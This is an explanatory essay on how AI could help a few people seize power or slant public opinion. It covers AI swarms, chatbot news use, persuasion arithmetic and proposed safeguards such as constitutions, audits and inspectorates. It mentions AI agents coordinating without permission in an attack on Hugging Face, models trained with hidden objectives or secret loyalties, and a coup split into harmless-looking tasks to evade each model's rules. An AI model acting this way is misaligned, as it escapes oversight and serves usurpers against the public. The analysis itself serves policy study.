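In a January 2026 *Science* paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues discuss possible future campaigns. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards one goal, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts are easy to detect because they post the same text at the same time. The members of a swarm could each write differently, take part in real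 communities for months, and share what worked with each other.

The main danger described in the article is a false consensus. A person who sees a dozen apparently unconnected neighbours oppose the rent cap may conclude that most of the town does. Hume thought that a ruler's power rests on what people suppose others think. A swarm would influence those beliefs, and could make people in a popular opposition think they were alone.

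This is a forecast, but some of what it describes already exists. Chatbots can persuade people in conversation, and OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another without permission in the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm would still need thousands of accounts that platforms did not remove and communities willing to welcome strangers. If one group owned both the platform and the model, it could provide the accounts itself and tell its moderators to leave them alone.

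### Why nobody can count the cases

The cases prove that several kinds of steering are possible. One employee can change a popular chatbot's instructions, a government can make every lawful chatbot in its country follow its rules, and real newspapers can end up publishing work credited to people who do not exist.

Nobody can tell from the documented cases how common steering is. If investigators have exposed 20 campaigns, those may be nearly all of them or one in a hundred. Careless operators are also more likely to be caught, so the known cases probably make steering look clumsier than it is. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore adds, in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, that people targeted by such campaigns have a reason to keep quiet about it.

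Researchers also can't use these cases to measure how steering affects opinion, because the cases have no comparison group. Thousands of people read Grok's answers in July 2025, but nobody knows what those people would have thought without them.

### The American midterms of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November let observers look for effects in a real vote. Sponsors spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to estimates by the Wesleyan Media Project. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but the Democrats won in a landslide. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won after his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, ran an AI-made advertisement that showed him hiding in a Trojan horse.

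Strategists quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) say the advertisements failed because they were absurd, and one voter remembered only that they were obviously fake. That explanation is plausible, but the result alone doesn't show whether the advertisements helped or hurt. A candidate who lost by six points might have lost by five or seven without them. Voters were unhappy with the Republicans for many other reasons. The election is reasonable evidence that AI advertising could not overcome a strong national swing, but very weak evidence about its effect in a close race. A Republican strategist in Texas expects that voters won't be able to recognise such advertisements by 2028.

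Foreign campaigns also seem to have achieved little. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but there was no surge around election day and no sign that anyone had altered votes. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another. In early October Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign aimed at Israel and France as well as the United States, produced more than 150,000 posts on X and used over 1,000 automated accounts to promote them. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that most small campaigns fail because they never reach a real audience. He thinks the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which an election result can't measure.

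*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that most chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, in which chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about the election, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves.

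*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, audited the answers ChatGPT gave real users in the last days before the vote. The 160 participants, from five states with competitive Senate races, asked the same questions from their own accounts with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and then off. With memory on, the answers shifted very slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to people who asked how to vote. The slant came from emphasis, since the sources and tone hardly changed.

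These preliminary results, based on two AI models' judgments of slant, suggest that accommodation was real but slight. They can't rule out steering by the company, because the researchers measured the difference between two answers from the same chatbot to the same person. If OpenAI had slanted every answer in one direction, the slant would have appeared in both and cancelled out.

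## Surveys of how many people use and trust AI for news

A company that slanted its chatbot's answers could directly influence only the people who read them. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, estimates how many people get news from chatbots in its *Digital News Report*. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed nearly 100,000 people online in 48 markets in January and February, with quotas for age and gender, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026). An online survey leaves out people without internet access, so it probably overstates chatbot use in countries where many people are offline. The figures also depend on how accurately people remember where they got their news.

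*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a Reuters Institute report, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. In the youngest age group, 17% use it for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Use reached 14% in South Korea but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain.

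People who use chatbots for news tend to read a lot of other news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Most chatbot users also get news from social and video platforms, since 54% of all respondents do and counting chatbots as well raises the total only to 56%. Programs choose much of what people see on those platforms, so the share of people who already get news through AI intermediaries is far larger than the 10% who use chatbots for it.

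People who read several outlets have the best chance of noticing a chatbot's slant. But they may also be the ones their friends ask about politics, much like the informed group that Guriev and Treisman think a ruler must silence or buy off. If these readers missed the slant, they could pass it on to people who have never used a chatbot.

The Reuters Institute also asked people who use chatbots for news what they do with them. The most common use was asking follow-up questions about a story (42%), while 33% asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a source is. Checking sources ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. If Waight and colleagues are right about training data, people there who distrust their newspapers and ask a chatbot to check them may get an answer that the model partly learned from those newspapers.

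### What the 4% measures

In the report, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* explains that this share includes people who never use chatbots for news. However, the article's summary puts the 4% in the same sentence as the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news, which makes it look as though 96% of users rarely check a source.

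Only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Tobitt reports that 42% of these users say they regularly click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The 42% amounts to about 4% of all people in those markets, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The search and social media figures are higher partly because more people get news there, so they don't prove that chatbot users are less careful. The 42% may still be too high, since people tend to report what they think they ought to do.

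### News, elections and everything else

A tenant who asks a chatbot whether a rent cap would make housing more affordable may not consider this getting news. Two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, show how much the definition of getting news matters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults surveyed in February, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers another 5,273 surveyed in October.

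| What American adults say they do | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% |
| Use chatbots for any purpose | About 50% |
| Use chatbots to search for information | About 40% |
| Use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Use chatbots for suggestions on how to vote | About 3% |

The last figure is 40% of the 8% who used chatbots for election information. Most of that 8% wanted to know where candidates stood (76%) or whether something they had heard was accurate (71%).

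Pew's 13% is about twice the Reuters Institute's American figure, probably because it includes people who get news from a chatbot less than once a week. Pew also seems to have found growth where the Reuters Institute found none. In August 2025, 2% of Americans often got news from chatbots and 7% sometimes did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. By November 2026, Pew was reporting that about one American in seven got news this way, according to *Опрос* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The Reuters Institute did its interviews at the start of the year, so it may have missed a later rise.

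The gap between using AI for news and using it for general questions is not limited to the United States. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 24% of people across six countries used AI every week to look for information, but only 6% used it for news. An Israeli survey of 1,226 adults, reported in ynet's *78% שואלים על בריאות, רק 25% כותבים קוד*, found a much higher figure for news, 55%, but only among AI users. Of those users, 78% ask AI about health. A company that wanted political influence would therefore have many users who came for other reasons and already relied on its answers.

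People may also start getting AI-written news without choosing to. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and roughly seven in ten of those say they are unlikely to start within a year, but search engines show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*, Apple announced after the elections that more than 20 news organisations, including the Associated Press, Newsmax and the BBC, would supply news to the AI version of its assistant Siri. This may make Siri's answers more accurate, but Apple also decides which outlets take part.

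### Whether people trust the answers

Across the *Digital News Report*'s markets, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots is 44% among the 10% of people who use them for news, and 17% among everyone else.

Countries with more trust in AI also tend to use it more. Differences in trust statistically account for about four-fifths of the differences in use (R² = 0.81, according to The Decoder). Nigeria, Kenya and India are high on both, while Britain, Germany and the United States are low. The correlation doesn't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. If trust leads people to try chatbots, the remaining non-users are mostly sceptics and growth may slow, but if regular use builds trust, today's low trust figures will rise as more people use chatbots regularly. In Israel, daily users trusted AI almost as much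 as Wikipedia (49% had high trust in AI and 53% in Wikipedia). Regular use may have built that trust, or people who already trusted AI may have become daily users.

Two researchers at the University of Strathclyde in Scotland surveyed 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (2026). Those who used AI most for political purposes were more engaged in politics and trusted traditional media more. The researchers had expected to find that people turn to chatbots after losing faith in newspapers and television, but only 9.6% said they used AI because they distrusted other sources. Overall, 29% trusted chatbots for political information and about 61% didn't.

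For now, most users seem to use chatbots in addition to other news sources. This makes a slant easier to discover if people compare the chatbot's answers with those sources. In Israel, only about 38% check AI's answers against other sources, and only 53% know that AI can present false information. Distrust may also protect people less than it seems, since noticing the bias made little difference in Fisher and colleagues' small experiment.

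### From one person's opinion to a country's

A rough estimate of how far a slanted system could move a whole population multiplies three numbers:

average shift = share of people exposed × share of those using a system slanted the same way × persuasion effect

The inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts. The 5- and 10-point effects are similar in size to those researchers found when chatbots argued openly for a policy. A brief or hidden slant could have a smaller effect.

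| Illustration | Exposed | Using a system slanted the same way | Persuasion effect | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots used for news, some of them slanted | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| Search summaries with a weak slant | 60% | 50% | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| One slanted system that nearly everyone uses | 80% | 100% | 10 points | 8 points |

The last result is 32 times the first. Greater persuasiveness accounts for only a factor of two, and the rest comes from reaching eight times as many people and from the lack of alternatives. An elite might therefore gain more from buying a rival or becoming the default assistant on every phone than from making its chatbot more persuasive. The American market is already fairly concentrated, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT and about a quarter using Gemini. Roughly one in ten or fewer use Grok, the chatbot whose owner has most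 openly tried to steer it.

An average shift of 8 points on a 100-point attitude scale can change more or less than 8% of votes, depending on how many people start near the point where they would switch sides. Suppose people vote for a rent cap if their support for it is above 50, and a chatbot lowers the support of 80% of them by 10 points, for an average shift of 8. Only people who started between 50 and 60 can switch. If 5% of voters started there, the cap loses 4% of the vote. If 25% did, it loses 20%. On an issue where nearly everyone has a firm opinion, a large average shift might change very few votes, and some of the people whose opinions changed won't vote.

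The formula also treats influence as a one-time event. In the experiments, roughly 40% of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. If a chatbot moved someone by 5 points every month, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived to the next, the total shift would be 5 points after the first conversation, 7 after the second and 7.8 after the third, and would level off at about 8.3. But if each conversation had only half the effect of the one before, because the person had already heard the arguments, the total would fall to about 4.5 after the second and 3.1 after the third, and would eventually disappear. Nobody has tested which pattern is closer to the truth.

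Opposing arguments can also reduce the average shift in opinion. In the first illustration, half of the chatbot users have a neutral system. If their system were slanted equally hard the other way, the average shift would be zero, though the two groups' opinions would have moved apart. The formula leaves out conversation between people, which could either correct the slant or spread it to those who never use AI.

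It also assumes that the people exposed are as easy to persuade as everyone else, but current users may be harder to persuade. People who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%) are more likely to use chatbots for news, and they may hold firmer opinions than most. If chatbots later spread to people who seldom follow politics, the persuasion effect could rise along with the share exposed.

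### Whom people trust to control AI

Americans have little confidence in either of the institutions most likely to control advanced AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The Next Web reports that 59% have little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly.

The modest rise in distrust of the government combines two larger changes in opposite directions. The share who lack confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Trump returned to office between the two surveys, and many people seem to have been judging the government in office at the time rather than whether any government should have this power. If so, public distrust is a weaker safeguard than the 67% suggests, because a president who used AI to entrench himself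 would face the most suspicion from people who already opposed him.

These questions don't directly measure fear that a few people will control AI. Someone might lack confidence in a company because she thinks it is careless, without suspecting that its leaders want to rule. A question about political power comes closer, though it concerns older technology. Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Get News Relates to How They Engage in Public Life* reports that about seven in ten Americans say social media companies have too much political power, and 55% say the same of news outlets. Many people therefore already object to private control over what the public reads, but they still use the platforms. Americans under 30 use AI more than older Americans do and are also more likely to expect it to harm society.

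In 2024, 70% of the AI experts Pew surveyed and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Such inaccuracies could occur even if nobody was trying to steer the answers.

### Estimates of the chance of a seizure of power

Few of the best-known expert probabilities about AI are estimates of whether someone would use it to seize power. Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are personal judgements about human extinction, so they exclude a coup that left everyone alive. Davidson's 40% is closer to the subject, but it is only his judgement of how likely a sudden jump in software is once AI does AI research.

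Estimating the probability of a coup from Davidson's 40% figure requires several more guesses. Suppose that after such a jump there is a 25% chance that a few people have sole control of the leading system, a 20% chance that they then try to seize power, and a 25% chance that they succeed. Multiplying these by 40% gives a 0.5% chance of a coup. Doubling each of the three invented numbers would raise the result to 4%, so moderate disagreements about each step can produce an eightfold difference in the estimate. Both estimates leave out takeovers that need no sudden jump in software, such as a president ordering an army of robots to keep him in office.

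## Safeguards against control of AI by a few

Proposed safeguards against a few people seizing power with AI apply to the AI model itself, the company that builds it, relations between companies and governments, and the supply of information to the public. Many of these safeguards are weak because the people they are meant to restrain also control them.

### Rules inside the model

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company shares the worry that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation usurpers have needed. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

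When Claude judges whether a bid for power is legitimate, Anthropic wants it to consider whether the person is using a fair process or relying on fraud and force, whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic forbids Claude from helping with the most extreme and blatant attempts, however good the argument for them seems, and leaves milder cases to Claude's judgement.

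OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions override those from users. OpenAI promises in the document not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or weakening people's participation in civic life. OpenAI also instructs the models not to pursue goals of their own, including raising OpenAI's revenue. But OpenAI writes the highest-ranking rules, so it can also change them.

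In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents to refuse orders that would break important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, no matter who gives the orders. The advantage is that a legislature has already chosen the rules, and voters can replace that legislature.

Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law, but this may not be enough, as one of its scenarios shows. A company trains an AI engineer to carry out any legal instruction. Some staff want stricter ethical limits, but managers reject the limits as bad for productivity. If the chief executive then tells the system to build a secret loyalty into the next model, it complies because no law forbids this. Forethought wants systems that do AI research to specifically refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. A ruler who controls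 the legislature could also change the law before giving the AI an order. A model that checked whether the law had been changed fairly might still refuse, but then people would depend on the model's judgement and on the company that shaped it.

Nobody can test these rules on a real coup. A plotter could also divide the plan into tasks that look harmless. One copy of the model might draft an emergency decree for a training exercise, while another reschedules maintenance at the state broadcaster and a third moves some drones to a base near the capital. Each copy could follow its rules and still help the coup, because it would have no information about the other tasks.

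The simplest way for a company's leaders to remove such rules is to retrain the model. Letting the public help write the rules doesn't prevent that. Anthropic once worked with a non-profit to ask about 1,000 Americans how they would change Claude's constitution, but a critic writing in Obsolete objects that the company alone decides what to do with the answers. Amodei said in February that representative governments might eventually contribute to the constitution, but that legislatures were currently too slow.

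### Checks inside the company

Because leaders can change a model's rules, Forethought also wants limits on what they can do alone. It recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives from secretly using a model that doesn't refuse requests. For example, a chief executive who wanted to use such a model might need approval from the head of security and an outside auditor, and the system would keep a record the executive couldn't delete.

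Forethought recommends that developers publish their models' rules and share information about what the models can do and how the company is using its computing power. Outsiders should then be able to ask why, for example, a million copies of a model are working on an unexplained project. Forethought also recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. If a legislature's auditors had AI with the same hacking and legal skills as the chief executive's, they could search for the security holes and legal loopholes he planned to use.

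Evidence suggests that audits can uncover a model's hidden objectives when auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was far weaker than a superintelligence that might be trying to deceive them.

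Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This could give auditors much of what the fourth team lacked. Unless a law backs the promise, Anthropic could withdraw the access when auditors most need it.

Formal authority can fail, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. He was not trying to seize political power, and the employees chose freely to support him. But the board's legal right to dismiss him had little effect without the support of the people who did the company's work. If AI did that work, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on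 whose instructions the AI followed.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that he could not remove government oversight by himself and might never consider seizing power unless he saw a clear opportunity. The second point is plausible but hard to test. A leader might also weaken the safeguards for ordinary commercial reasons and notice the opportunity only later.

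### A standards body without a government behind it

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an outside body to test the most advanced AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for the new body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked, models would have to pass them before they could be sold in the United States.

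The White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, and the three companies are now planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

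The proposed authority would support outside testing, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting accidents and turn the companies' voluntary promises into definite standards. Its planners haven't decided who could join or whether it would test models itself. It only partly resembles FINRA, which is overseen by a government agency that can overrule it.

Meta and Nvidia argue that the authority would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, Infobae reports. The authority's founders don't expect to assess Meta or most open-weight developers at first, which weakens the objection. But the founders would help decide which models are advanced enough to need testing, and a rule that costs Google little could ruin a small company. Meta and Nvidia also have commercial interests. Zuckerberg instead wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, which offers no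 protection if the company's leaders are the danger.

A committee of three companies that coordinate privately and answer to no public authority could itself become a narrow elite. Open meetings and seats for rivals would reduce that danger. The planned tests mainly assess whether a model is safe to release. To protect against a coup, the auditors would also have to look for hidden loyalties and check who can use the models the companies keep to themselves.

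### What governments have promised and proposed

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House that Trump announced in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

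These dates make the accord more definite, but it has no means of enforcement. The committees belong to the companies' own boards, and the companies choose their own auditors. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and would do little to stop a chief executive who was entitled to use those systems.

Altman described three more ambitious arrangements to OpenAI's staff in October, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. The first was an inspectorate that would audit the strongest AI systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The second would merge the leading laboratories into one international organisation, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that would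 supply AI to its member countries. In the third, a single company's AI would improve itself until the company was rich enough to cut off its rivals' supply of chips.

Altman called the last outcome "terrible" and reportedly favours the inspectorate, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Infobae says OpenAI will decide within a year which arrangement to officially support.

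An inspectorate leaves several developers in place to check one another, but it can work only where governments let it in. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI inspectorate would also need China to take part. It could probably count the chips in large data centres, but it would have more trouble telling whether they were being used to design medicines or to train a dangerous model.

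A merged laboratory would end the race between its members, but it would also remove the rivals who could examine its systems. Its protection against a coup would therefore depend almost entirely on how the member countries shared control. If one country held the computers and employed the guards, its president might take over the computers before the other members could respond.

Amodei has argued for joint oversight of AI by several elected governments. In an interview that Obsolete quotes, he said a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". Under joint oversight, a president who wanted AI to help him cancel an election would need foreign governments to agree. That protection would be strongest if the AI's computers were spread across those countries, so that he couldn't ignore the other governments. Amodei says such an arrangement would take years to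 build, but Obsolete points out that he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive next year.

His more immediate proposals rely on the American government. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants it to have authority to block unsafe models and to require evaluators inside companies. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a law, though the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

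Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam's objection that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The danger is real, as Anthropic had to close access to its model Fable 5 temporarily earlier in 2026 after the government restricted it. A president with that power could use it against a company whose chatbot criticised him and cite safety as the reason.

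Amodei has also proposed limits on the state, including restrictions on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with officials, according to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. Forethought would go further and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. It would also have armies buy their AI systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not spread to all of them. These rules would answer much of Le Pogam's objection, but the government would have to impose them on itself, and a president could suspend them in an emergency unless courts and officers resisted.

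### Keeping several sources of information

A company or government could use AI to slant what people read even if nobody can use it to seize power by force. The easiest remedy is for companies to publish their system prompts, as xAI does for Grok. Readers could then spot many crude instructions to slant answers, but not a slant introduced in training. Since a published prompt may be incomplete, an independent auditor should compare it with the one in use.

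European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they collected it from. The summary could show that a ministry's website supplied a lot of text, but it would probably miss the ministry's articles on the hundreds of commercial sites that reprinted them. Waight and colleagues found much of the scripted Chinese news on such sites.

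Competing assistants help most when their owners want different things, as the formal models showed. Regulators could block mergers between these owners and require phones to offer a choice of assistant, as the European Union already does for web browsers. They could also require companies to let users take their saved conversations to a rival, since a person who has confided in one chatbot for two years may not want to start again. A government could still undo these measures by pressuring every company to give users the same message.

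Public institutions can also build AI. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods are all public. A tenant could use such a model to check a commercial chatbot's answer about a rent cap, and researchers could trace a slant in the model's answers to its source. But Apertus is much weaker than the leading commercial models, and few people use it. Its makers also respected websites' requests not to use their text, which is fair to publishers but could leave a public model relying more heavily on articles that governments give away.

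A government could capture a public AI developer as it might capture a public broadcaster, by cutting its budget or replacing its directors. People who had already downloaded the developer's earlier model could keep running it, whereas they couldn't keep an independent television station on the air after its takeover. The earlier model would have no information about later events, so they would need other sources for those.

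### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Many of these safeguards would be easier to apply if only a few companies built advanced AI, but those few would then have more power.

One argument for having fewer AI developers is that competition discourages pauses, since a company that stops to fix a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals were applying similar standards. Three companies can agree on a pause more easily than thirty, and inspectors can visit all of their data centres. Releasing a model's weights to the public is also irreversible. If a model could help one person in a million make a deadly virus, its developer could stop offering it but couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

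Concentrating control of AI in a few hands might protect people from a tyrant if a dictatorship would otherwise build superintelligence first. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly for this reason. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would prevent any elite from controlling a superintelligence if every country obeyed it, but if only some did, the most powerful system would belong to a government or company that had ignored the ban.

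Supporters of wide access reply that fear of AI could itself persuade people to accept rule by a few. Altman warned in August that people frightened of losing control might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", according to *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026). In a later interview with Politico, reported by Khaama Press, he accepted that broad access would bring some hacking and fraud. Societies usually recover from fraud, but a government with obedient robot soldiers might be impossible to remove. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, goes further and argues that broad access itself provides security. Defenders with good models can repair their software before attackers exploit it, and the public doesn't have to trust a few companies to defend everyone.

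Calls for strict rules also warrant suspicion when they come from leading companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that cheaper open-weight models also threaten their business (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Altman's position also suits OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed and would still control the AI it offered to everyone.

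An invented example shows how the number of developers affects the risk of a disaster and the risk of a takeover. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 10% chance of having leaders who would try to take power. Those leaders can succeed only if the leaders of every other developer join them. All these chances are independent.

| Developers | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance that developers' leaders take power |
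|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost zero |

If both outcomes are equally bad, two developers are safer than one or ten. But a race could make each of ten developers more careless, which would raise the 40%. If the person who wants power is a president who can command all the companies, the last column might stay at 10% however many developers there are, and extra developers would then only add to the risk of disaster.

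The number of developers can also differ from the number of people who share control. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single national project unless they need one to reduce other dangers, and to protect any such project against a coup. Its leaders could be required to get permission from a court, the legislature and an allied government before using the most dangerous capabilities, while outside groups had access to the rest. A president could find it harder to misuse one laboratory under these rules than ten companies that all depended on him for permits and contracts. However, the rules would slow the response to an emergency, and a president who wanted to remove the other institutions from control would probably start by declaring an emergency.
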